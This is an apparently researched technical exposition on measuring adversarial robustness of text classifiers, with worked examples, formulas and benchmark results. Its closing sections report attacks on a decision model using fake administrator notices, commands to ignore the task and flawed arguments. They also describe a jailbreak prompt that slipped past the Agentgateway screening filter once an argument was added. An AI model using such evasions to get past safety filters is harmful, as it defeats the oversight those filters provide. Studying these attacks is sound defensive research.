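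If a search ends while the status is still "searching", TextAttack records a failed attack. For the invented log, TextAttack's running tally would show 640 succeeded, 300 failed and 60 skipped. The 300 failures would include both the 180 robust documents and the 120 unfinished ones.

Even without a query limit, an attack can be recorded as "failed" before the program has tried every admissible variant. According to TextAttack's *Search Methods API Reference*, a method runs until it succeeds or "search is exhausted". A greedy search is exhausted when it has no words left to change, by which point it has tested only a small part of the admissible set. An optional setting also restricts the greedy search to the first N words of a long text, so a review counts as a failed attack if its prediction flips only when a later word is changed.

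The query limit is infinite by default. If a tester sets a finite limit, the software detects when that limit ends a search, as TextAttack's *Goal Functions API Reference* explains. Each result stores the number of queries, so the tester can identify the 120 documents with unfinished searches by comparing that number with the limit.

TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* gives a worked example in which a misspelling attack ran on 200 film-review texts. The classifier got 43 wrong before any attack, the attack flipped 128, and it failed on the other 29. The page correctly gives an attack success rate of 128/157 = 81.5% and an accuracy under attack of 29/200 = 14.5%, but it overstates the result by describing the classifier as having "resisted" the 29 failed attacks. The results show only that robust accuracy is at most 14.5%.

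Another package, OpenAttack, flags each document that exceeds the query limit and reports the total, so the 120 would be visible. But it divides successes by all the documents it receives, so the log's attack success rate would drop from 68.1% to 64.0%. PyRIT, a testing tool from Microsoft, has a separate label for undetermined outcomes. A robustness log needs that label and another for documents for which the program has tested every variant.

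### Averages over budgets

Each of these figures applies to one replacement budget. Wang and colleagues define certified accuracy at δ replacements as

CertAcc(δ) = (number of documents with r_j ≥ δ) / N,

where r_j is the number of replacements that the certificate for document j covers. As written, the formula does not mention the true label. It gives an accuracy only if the tester excludes misclassified documents from the count in the numerator.

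Wang and colleagues also report the average of r_j, which equals CertAcc(1) + CertAcc(2) + CertAcc(3) and so on, because a document with r_j = 3 counts once in each of the first three terms. The average doesn't show how the certificates are distributed. It is 2 if every document is certified for two replacements, and also if half are certified for four and the rest for none. Certified accuracy at one replacement is 100% in the first case and 50% in the second. Reporting certified accuracy at every budget shows this difference.

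### Counting words instead of documents

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, propose a measure called ρ. They pair every correctly classified document with every word in the classifier's vocabulary and put the word at each position of the document in turn. A pair counts as safe if the label stays correct at all positions, and ρ is the share of safe pairs. They also define κ(w), the share of documents that word w can flip. The two are related by

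ρ = 1 − (average of κ(w) over the vocabulary).

ρ can be high even when no document is robust. If, for each document, exactly one word in a vocabulary of 30,000 flips the prediction, then no document is robust at r = 1 and robust accuracy is zero. But each document still contributes 29,999/30,000 to ρ, so ρ is 99.997%.

Real classifiers show the same contrast. For BERT, ρ was 90.9% on news topics and 83.8% on film reviews. Yet Xu and colleagues' attack, which replaces a single word, succeeded on 82.7% and 93.5% of the correctly classified test documents, even though it had to keep sentence similarity above 0.8. One measure can also improve while the other worsens. Adversarial training on film reviews lowered the attack's success rate against BERT from 93.5% to 69.3%, but ρ on the test set also fell slightly, from 77.2% to 76.2%.

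Calculating ρ exactly is slow. A 43-word news text has about 1.3 million possible replacements, and testing them took 720 seconds per text. Xu and colleagues therefore use the gradient to estimate which replacements are most likely to change the label, test those first, and stop after m in a row fail to change it. They count everything still untested as safe. This can count an unsafe pair as safe but never the reverse, so the computed ρ is an upper bound. For BERT, their estimates were 91.5% on news and 86.4% on film reviews, which are 0.6 and 2.6 points above the exact values. A larger m brings the estimate closer to the exact value but takes longer.

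The measure also doesn't account for meaning or fluency. If "terrible" replaces "good" and the label changes, ρ goes down, although the new label may be right. A classifier that gives every document the same label has a ρ of 100%. The per-word figure κ is more useful for diagnosis. For example, Xu and colleagues noticed that a classifier repeatedly labeled business news as technology news when "online" was inserted. On film reviews, some words changed the labels of as many as 49.4% of the documents, so at least that share was not robust to a one-word replacement when any word could be used.

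### Sampling error

Another random sample of 1,000 reviews would give somewhat different figures. For a share p of n documents, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For the log's accuracy under attack, this gives 0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.21/1,000), or 27.2% to 32.8%. For the certified share of 18%, it gives 15.6% to 20.4%. To cover robust accuracy, the tester should use a range from the lower end of the second interval to the upper end of the first, or 15.6% to 32.8%.

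Adding documents can only partly narrow this range. With 10,000 reviews and the same proportions, it would still run from 17.2% to 30.9%, because 12% of the documents would remain undecided. Beyond a certain point, it is better to use queries to finish checking the undecided documents than to test new ones.

Small samples are common when each check takes a lot of computation. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used 1,000 documents for most datasets but only 50 for Fake-News. If 46 of 50 documents are robust, the share is 92%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 97%. This interval uses Wilson's method because the simple formula is inaccurate for shares this close to 100%. Averaging over three networks, as that study did, does not remove this uncertainty if all three are tested on the same 50 documents.

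The formula also assumes a random sample. Wang and colleagues chose 2,000 documents at random for each dataset, while Abad Rocamora and colleagues took the first 1,000 from each test set. The first documents are a poor sample if, for instance, the file lists all negative reviews before the positive ones.

When two classifiers are tested on the same documents, the tester should compare them document by document. Suppose classifier A survives the attack on 300 of 1,000 documents and classifier B on 330. Only A survives on 20 documents, and only B on 50. The difference is 3 points, with a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 4.6. Treating the two results as separate samples would give an interval of −1.1 to 7.1, which includes zero and so would not establish a difference.

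None of these intervals covers variation between training runs. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, one of three Mamba networks trained with interval bounds predicted the same class for almost every input. Its accuracy was 51.9%, and its certified share was similar. The paper excludes networks with accuracy below 55% or with more than 80% of predictions in one class. Readers can apply such a rule only if a report gives both the accuracy and the share of predictions in the most often predicted class.

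### Leaving out long documents

Long documents take the most queries, so testers are tempted to drop them. In the invented log, a review with m replaceable words has 1 + 2m² admissible texts, so 5,000 queries are enough for up to 49 replaceable words. Suppose the log splits as follows:

| Replaceable words | Documents | Misclassified | Flipped | Fully checked | Stopped | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
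| up to 49 | 800 | 50 | 570 | 180 | 0 | 22.5% |
| 50 or more | 200 | 10 | 70 | 0 | 120 | 0% to 60% |

A tester who used only the shorter reviews would report a robust accuracy of exactly 22.5%. That figure is correct for those reviews but doesn't determine the robust accuracy on the rest. Dropping only the 120 unfinished reviews is no better. The result, 180/880 = 20.5%, looks exact, but it holds for the full test set only if the unfinished reviews are robust as often as the others.

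When the budget is a fixed number of changes, a test on short documents will tend to understate robust accuracy. In Abad Rocamora and colleagues' exhaustive checks of single-character edits, the news texts that passed averaged 248 characters and the others averaged 221. For film-review sentences, the averages were 110 and 93. Yang and colleagues' results for full reviews and single sentences agree with this. If the budget is a percentage of the text, the bias could go the other way.

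In this example, the tester could feasibly finish checking the long reviews. If the longest have 200 replaceable words, each review has at most 80,001 admissible texts, and all 120 together need fewer than 9.7 million queries, which take less than three hours at 1,000 texts per second. Where a full check needs too many queries, the tester can check a smaller random sample of long documents and weight the results by each group's share of the test set. Here the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, which again give a range of 18% to 30%.

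### A report that others can check

A report needs enough detail for another person to rebuild the admissible sets, rerun the classifier and recalculate the percentages. For the invented test, it might contain these fields:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Classifier | published weights file, lowercases text, no length limit |
| Documents | 1,000 film reviews drawn at random, with their identifiers |
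| Admissible set | published candidate list with two words per replaceable word, minimum similarity 0.7, r = 2 |
| What counts as robust | correct label on the original and on every variant |
| Method | all variants in order of number of replacements, stopping at the first flip or after 5,000 queries |
| Outcomes | 60 misclassified, 640 flipped, 180 fully checked, 120 stopped |
| Documents without variants | 12 of the 180 fully checked |
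| Accuracy | 94.0%, with 52% of predictions "positive" |
| Attack success rate | 640/940 = 68.1% |
| Accuracy under attack | 300/1,000 = 30.0% |
| Robust accuracy | 18.0% to 30.0%, or 15.6% to 32.8% with sampling error |
| Robust accuracy by length | 22.5% up to 49 replaceable words, 0% to 60% above |
| Human check of labels | 90 of 100 random variants keep the original's label |

The tester should also publish one line per document. For "a moving and funny film", the line would give the true label "positive", the original score of 1.05, the size of the admissible set (19 texts), and the outcome "flipped". It should also include the text that flipped the prediction, "a stirring and humorous film", and its score of −0.05. If the two-word variants begin with those containing "stirring", this is the eighth text scored, after the original and the six one-word variants.

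## From tested documents to the classifier as a whole

A classifier can be robust on one document and fail on another that differs by one word. "A moving and funny film" is robust at r = 1. Suppose another review says "a moving and odd film", where "odd" has weight 0.1 and no candidates. This review scores 1.0 + 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.85 = 0.35, so the prediction is "positive". Replacing "moving" with "stirring" lowers the score to −0.45 and flips the prediction. Replacing "moving" with "touching" (−0.05) or "film" with "movie" (−0.15) also flips it, so three of the four one-word variants change the prediction.

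The proof for "a moving and funny film" is still correct. "Odd" is not on the candidate list for "funny", so the new review is outside the admissible set that the proof covered. Replacing "moving" with "stirring" lowers the score by 0.8 in both reviews, but only the review with "funny" scores high enough to keep its prediction. Whether a replacement is harmless depends on the rest of the document, so testing it in one document does not show that it is harmless in others.

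### Why a useful classifier usually has a flip somewhere

Perhaps enough training could remove every flip from every document. For most candidate lists this is impossible, and the proof is short.

Suppose one admissible replacement turns each document in the chain x₀, x₁, …, xₙ into the next, and f(x₀) ≠ f(xₙ). Let xᵢ be the last document with the same prediction as x₀. It cannot be xₙ, so there is a next document, xᵢ₊₁, and its prediction differs from that of xᵢ. This next document is a one-word variant of xᵢ, so xᵢ has a flip at r = 1.

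It follows that a classifier robust on every document must give the same prediction all along every chain.

The film review is at the start of such a chain. "A moving and funny film" scores 1.05, "a stirring and funny film" 0.25 and "a stirring and humorous film" −0.05. The second text is vulnerable, even though it is a variant of the robust review. Such a variant exists whenever a document has a largest safe budget k and the rules consist only of a fixed list of replacements for each word. Some set of k + 1 replacements then flips the prediction. Undoing one of them gives a text that is k replacements away from the original, still has the original prediction, and flips with a single replacement.

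Under the same kind of rules, whether every document is robust does not depend on the budget r. If every document is robust at r = 1, the prediction stays the same along any chain of single-word replacements, so every document is robust at any r.

Jia and colleagues base each position's list of admissible replacements on the original document. This prevents drift in meaning within one document's admissible set, but meaning can still drift along a chain of documents, because each document in the chain is an original with its own lists.

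How far the chains reach depends on the candidate list. Kamps, Marx and colleagues found in *Using WordNet to Measure Semantic Orientations of Adjectives* that WordNet connects "good" to "bad" in four steps: good, sound, heavy, big, bad. Each neighbouring pair shares some meaning, and the path is short partly because "good" has 25 senses and "bad" has 14. With these synonyms as candidates, a chain runs from "a good film" through "a sound film", "a heavy film" and "a big film" to "a bad film". If a classifier labels the two ends differently, its prediction must change between at least one pair of neighbouring texts. WordNet's synonym links work in both directions, so each text in that pair has an admissible replacement that changes the prediction.

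Kamps and colleagues found 5,427 adjectives, a quarter of all those in WordNet, in one connected group that includes every adjective for expressing feelings or attitudes. The large group that Jia and colleagues found among word vectors likewise contains both "good" and "bad". If any word may replace any other, as in the certificates of Zeng and colleagues, n replacements can turn any n-word text into any other n-word text. A classifier robust on every document would then have to give all texts of the same length the same label.

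Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, reach the same conclusion for classifiers whose inputs are real numbers. One of their examples predicts class 1 for numbers above about 0.695 and class 0 for numbers below it. It classifies all five training points correctly, but however small a change we allow, some numbers are close enough to 0.695 for that change to flip the prediction, as happens with any classifier that isn't constant.

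Unlike the real numbers, text can have gaps. If no chain of replacements links a positive document to a negative one, a classifier can be robust on every document and still give the two different labels. A strict similarity threshold might create such a gap by removing "heavy" as a candidate replacement for "sound".

Designers can also build a classifier that ignores differences between linked words, as Jones and colleagues did for typing errors. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019) gives all the synonyms in a cluster the same code. But a word that already has a code keeps it, so two close synonyms can end up in different clusters, and replacing one with the other can still change the prediction.

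A tester can check for this problem before training by linking every word to its candidate replacements and seeing whether words such as "good" and "bad" fall in the same connected group. If they do, and no constraint blocks the path between them, training cannot produce a useful classifier that is robust on every document.

### Weaker claims about the classifier

Izza and Marques-Silva distinguish robustness claims about every possible input from claims about inputs that satisfy stated constraints or come from a stated distribution. The chain argument is a problem mainly for the first kind.

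A claim about a distribution gives the share of its documents that are robust. For the invented log of 1,000 film reviews, the tester could say that the classifier is correct and robust at r = 2 on at least 15.6% of reviews from that source. The guarantee by Zhou and colleagues for new prompts is also a claim of this kind, but it covers random changes instead of every admissible one. Such claims allow for some vulnerable documents and apply only to the stated source. A site with shorter or more ambivalent reviews could have a very different share of robust ones.

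A claim about a region covers every document that meets a condition, whether or not anyone has tested it. Suppose no admissible replacement in the classifier's vocabulary changes a weight by more than 0.8. Then every document that scores above 0.8, or at most −0.8, is robust at r = 1. "A moving and funny film" is in this region and "a moving and odd film" is not. The chain argument also applies within a region, so if a robust region contains documents with both predictions, no single replacement can turn a document with one prediction into a document with the other. In this example, the two groups are separated by the gap in scores between −0.8 and 0.8.

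*Beyond Robustness* (2021) shows how to use such a region in practice for classifiers built from decision trees. The classifier keeps its prediction inside a region where it is proven stable and abstains everywhere else. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) builds abstention into the network as an extra label and requires only that two inputs within a set distance never receive different ordinary labels.

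A useful classifier that can abstain can meet this weaker requirement on every input, but one replacement can still make it abstain. For example, a classifier that abstains between −0.8 and 0.8 would no longer label "A stirring and funny film", which scores 0.25. If a person reads the documents the classifier leaves unlabeled, an opponent can create extra work by changing one word but cannot get the wrong label.

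### Vulnerable documents near the test set

The chain argument shows that vulnerable documents exist, but they could be far from anything people write. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Double Perturbation*, measured how close they are to ordinary test sentences. They used 872 sentences from SST-2, a collection of single sentences from film reviews with positive and negative labels. For each sentence, they searched for a similar sentence on which one synonym swap changes the prediction:

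1. Choose a word in the sentence and a synonym for it, such as "film" and "movie", from the candidate list of Jia and colleagues. If several pairs are available, take the one whose two words get the most different scores when the classifier sees each word alone.
2. Create a neighbourhood of similar sentences. Hide one word at a time and let DistilBERT, a masked language model, propose up to 20 words that fit. The new sentence should sound natural but may mean something different.
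3. Make the synonym swap in each new sentence. If the prediction changes, the new sentence is a vulnerable document.
4. If none changes, keep the 20 most promising sentences and alter another word in each, up to a total of six.

For example, one network gives a negative label to a sentence that compares a film to "a bad high school production of grease". Changing "grease" to "musicals" keeps the prediction negative. But replacing "bad" with "unhealthy" in the new sentence makes the prediction positive.

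The first four networks in the table were trained for robustness, and all but the transformer used the interval-bound training of Jia and colleagues. The genetic attack searches for replacements, possibly of several words, that change the prediction on the original sentence. It was slow, so the researchers ran it on only 100 sentences. For the last column, they replaced up to six words at random instead of searching.

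| Classifier | Flip of the original found by genetic attack | Vulnerable document found nearby | Average words changed to reach it | Vulnerable document found by random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 23.0% | 96.0% | 1.3 | 22.3% |
| LSTM | 24.0% | 77.5% | 1.8 | 15.2% |
| Bag of words | 28.0% | 88.4% | 1.4 | 18.8% |
| Small transformer | 56.0% | 96.2% | 1.3 | 25.1% |
| BERT, ordinary training | 41.0% | 98.7% | 1.4 | not reported |

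The genetic attack failed on 77% of the sentences for the convolutional network, yet 96.0% had a vulnerable document nearby. So at least 73% must have withstood the attack and had a vulnerable document nearby. For the LSTM, the same calculation gives at least 54%. Both minimums are approximate because the genetic attack covered fewer sentences.

Most of these documents were very close to the original. The researchers tried every neighbour with at most two changed words and found vulnerable documents for 91.0% of the sentences with the convolutional network and 62.9% with the LSTM.

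Robust training did make a difference. Zhang and colleagues print 14 examples for the robust convolutional network, and in all of them the predicted label had a probability between 52% and 66%, both before and after the swap. In one, replacing "fun" with "enjoyable" in "a dirty, violent, highly fun movie" changed the prediction from 54% negative to 65% positive. By contrast, replacing "old" with "longtime" in "the movie is just a pretty old monster" changed the prediction of an LSTM with ordinary training from 94% negative to 94% positive.

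Robust training seems to have limited how far one swap could move the score, so mainly documents near the decision boundary remained vulnerable. Training could not remove the boundary, but if the convolutional network had abstained whenever its confidence was below 70%, none of the 14 swaps would have changed one label into the other.

### Whether the swaps preserved the sentiment

A changed prediction is not an error if the swap also changed the sentiment. To find out how often this happened, the researchers collected three human ratings per sentence for 100 of the successful examples. The sentiment stayed the same after the swap in 85% of the original sentences but only 71% of the constructed ones. Perhaps many documents were counted as vulnerable only because bad synonyms changed their sentiment.

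Some certainly are. One of the printed swaps replaces "back" with "backwards" in a sentence saying that an old style of horror film "is back". But the 29% failure rate for constructed sentences overstates the problem. People rated sentiment on a five-point scale, which the researchers reduced to negative, neutral and positive. A pair passed only if both versions were positive or both were negative, so two neutral ratings counted as a failure. The constructed sentences often mix praise and criticism, so some probably failed because both versions were rated neutral. The originals also failed 15% of the time, which leaves 14 percentage points that could be due to the construction.

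Even if we accept the objection in full and discard 29% of the vulnerable documents, we estimate that most test sentences still have a valid one nearby, about 68% for the convolutional network (0.71 × 96.0%) and 55% for the LSTM (0.71 × 77.5%). With only 100 rated examples, the 68% could be from about 59% to 76%, and both figures assume that the 71% applies equally to each network. They may also be too low, because the search stopped at the first vulnerable document near each sentence, and a sentence with an invalid one may also have a valid one.

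The ratings also don't affect the formal claim, because every swap came from the candidate list that the researchers used to train all four robust networks. Naturalness was a smaller problem, since people rated the constructed sentences 3.63 and the originals 3.87 on a scale from 1 to 5.

### Random documents and chosen documents

A robust share measured on a random test set estimates the chance that the next document from the same source will be robust. This is what the operator of a review site needs to know if reviewers write without thinking about the classifier. The share does not estimate the chance of failure when an opponent writes the document, because the opponent can look for documents on which the classifier fails.

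Suppose a spam filter is robust on 99% of the spam it catches. A spammer who can test drafts against the filter needs only one from the other 1%. If the drafts are random spam e-mails, the probability that 300 of them include a vulnerable one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A directed search usually needs fewer drafts. In the double-perturbation study of the robust convolutional network, random changes led to a vulnerable document for 22.3% of sentences, while a directed search found one for 96.0% in the same kind of neighbourhood.

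A spammer can use any spam that the filter lets through, so they don't need a vulnerable document to reword. Robustness on caught e-mails limits what the spammer can achieve by rewording them, but the spammer can also write new ones. The operator therefore also needs to know how many attempts it takes to write spam that passes from scratch. Limiting how often someone can test drafts helps only if the spammer has no similar classifier to practise on.

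The difference between random and chosen text is just as large when someone adds text instead of replacing words. In *JevOut*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) added background sentences to questions that a model called Jev had answered correctly. The sentences had to leave the right answer unchanged, and an attempt succeeded only if Jev chose a specific wrong answer fixed beforehand. One sentence written without knowledge of that wrong answer succeeded on 2.2% of 508 questions, one written with that knowledge on 16.9%, and a search with up to 64 attempts on 61.4%. Someone who tested only the uninformed sentences would have concluded that Jev was nearly immune to added background.

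### Insertions, deletions and paraphrases

Every variant in a word-replacement test has the same number of words in the same order as the original, so the test misses many ordinary rewordings. For example, "a film that moves you and makes you laugh" means much the same as "a moving and funny film", but "film" is its only word with a weight. It scores 0.1 − 0.85 = −0.75, so the classifier labels it negative. Longer lists of single-word synonyms would not produce this rewording.

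Added text can have the same effect even if it contains no criticism. "Movie" has a weight of −0.4, so if the reviewer adds a few neutral sentences that mention the word three times, the score falls from 1.05 to −0.15.

As Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, point out, inserting one word is enough to make a certificate for replacements inapplicable. Their own method covers insertions, deletions and replacements together. It is a form of randomized smoothing that deletes each word of a copy with a fixed probability p. If the top label has a share μ₁ of the votes and the second label a share μ₂, the result of the vote cannot change under

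r = ⌊log_p((2 + μ₂ − μ₁)/2)⌋

edits, where the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.9 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, this is log₀.₉(0.6) = 4.85, so any four edits are safe. Even a unanimous vote certifies only six. In practice the tester estimates the shares from 4,000 copies, and the certificate holds with 95% confidence.

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy without voting | Accuracy with voting | Median certified edits |
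|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

For spam, with p = 0.9, the median is already the maximum the formula allows. Certifying six edits protects against a few inserted or deleted words, but adding a ten-word sentence takes ten edits, more than any median in the table. *CERT-ED* also calculates that the insertion and deletion certificates of *Text-CRS* certify zero edits for any text longer than two words.

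Protection against one kind of change may not carry over to another. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested this on models that score texts instead of labelling them, including rerankers, which score how well a passage answers a search query. For a reranker with ordinary training, inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage raised its score 21.1% of the time. The rate was 21.8% after training against HotFlip's word-piece replacements and 0.2% after training on inserted sentences.

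In passage ranking, training on insertions did not help against replacements. HotFlip needed an average of 62 edits to push an irrelevant passage to the top of the ranking after ordinary training, 52 after training on insertions and 178 after training on replacements. Training on insertions did help reward models, which score a language model's answers, raising the average from 94 edits to 142. Training on paraphrases helped little against any of the attacks.

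### Added context and a decision model of 2026

Typed decision models, which appeared in 2026, choose from a fixed list of answers and give probabilities instead of writing text. They are text classifiers that receive their question and labels with each request. The best known is Jev, made by TypeSafe. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 862 questions and searched for changes that would turn Jev's correct answers into wrong ones without altering the right answer. Each final version was sent three times and counted as a flip only if at least two of the three answers were wrong. Jev gave a wrong answer to only 0.17% of repeated, unchanged requests.

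| Change to the request | Correct decisions flipped | Median queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| New order of the answer options | 2.4% | 24 |
| Paraphrase of one sentence | 8.0% | 18 |
| Synonyms | 9.1% | 109 |
| Changed characters | 24.1% | 578 |
| Added opinion of a third party | 57.5% | 24 |
| Added irrelevant background | 67.4% | 24 |
| Added flawed argument for a wrong answer | 77.2% | 24 |
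| Added notice from a fake administrator | 86.1% | 24 |
| Added command to ignore the task | 92.0% | 24 |

Synonyms and paraphrases barely affected Jev's answers, but added text did, even when it contained no command. In one test, Jev had to choose what a direct answer to "How many disposable virtual cards can I make per day?" must provide. It correctly chose "limit" with a confidence of 1.00 and kept that answer when the researchers replaced words, rephrased the sentence or reordered the options. When they added an argument that the account balance is the direct answer because the number of cards depends on it, Jev switched to "balance" with a confidence of at least 0.96.

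However, reordering the evidence in questions that require several steps of reasoning flipped 72% of decisions, although only 25 questions were suitable for this test.

The synonym search used at most 256 queries per question, so more than 9.1% of questions may be vulnerable. The comparison with added text is still striking, because the searches for background, opinions and arguments used at most 96 queries.

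A more serious doubt is whether the added text left the right answer unchanged. Hu and colleagues had language models review the altered requests, and the review discarded 57% of those with irrelevant background and about 31% of those with synonyms or flawed arguments. The first stage of the review agreed with another model's separate labels on only 75% of 52 altered requests. If we treat every discarded request as a failed attack, the success rate over all twelve methods falls from 46.3% to 32.3%. The rates are then roughly 53% for flawed arguments, 29% for irrelevant background and 6% for synonyms, so synonyms still succeed much less often than the other two.

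*JevOut* provides better evidence on this point because people checked its additions. Three annotators judged each of 250 successful additions without knowing whether it had changed the decision. For 91.6% of them, a majority found that the addition was natural, preserved the right answer and contained no evidence that should change that answer. The figure was 93.0% for additions that had passed the same automatic checks but did not change the decision.

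Abstaining at low confidence helps less here than it would have for the 14 printed examples from the robust convolutional network. In *JevOut*, the search succeeded on 45.5% of the questions for which Jev had initially given the correct answer a probability of at least 90%. Hu and colleagues simulated a service that acts on an answer only if Jev's confidence is at least 0.8. Among questions that Jev had already answered correctly and confidently, none of the answers the service acted on without an attack were wrong. Under attack, 58.7% of answers reached the threshold, and 23.5% of those were wrong.

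Eight open models share Jev's weakness. The researchers sent them the same altered requests, without searching for new alterations for each model. Changes to characters, words and sentences flipped 6% to 12% of each model's correct decisions, while added background, opinions and arguments flipped 54% to 91%.

They also tested Agentgateway, a program that screens requests before they reach a language model. It uses Jev to score each message from 0 to 3 by how strong an attempt it is to make the model drop its rules, and blocks messages that score 2 or more. A well-known prompt of this kind scored 2.5. With an added argument that the prompt was only a request for a particular answer format, it scored about 1.8 and got through in all three trials, although it still contained every instruction to break the rules.
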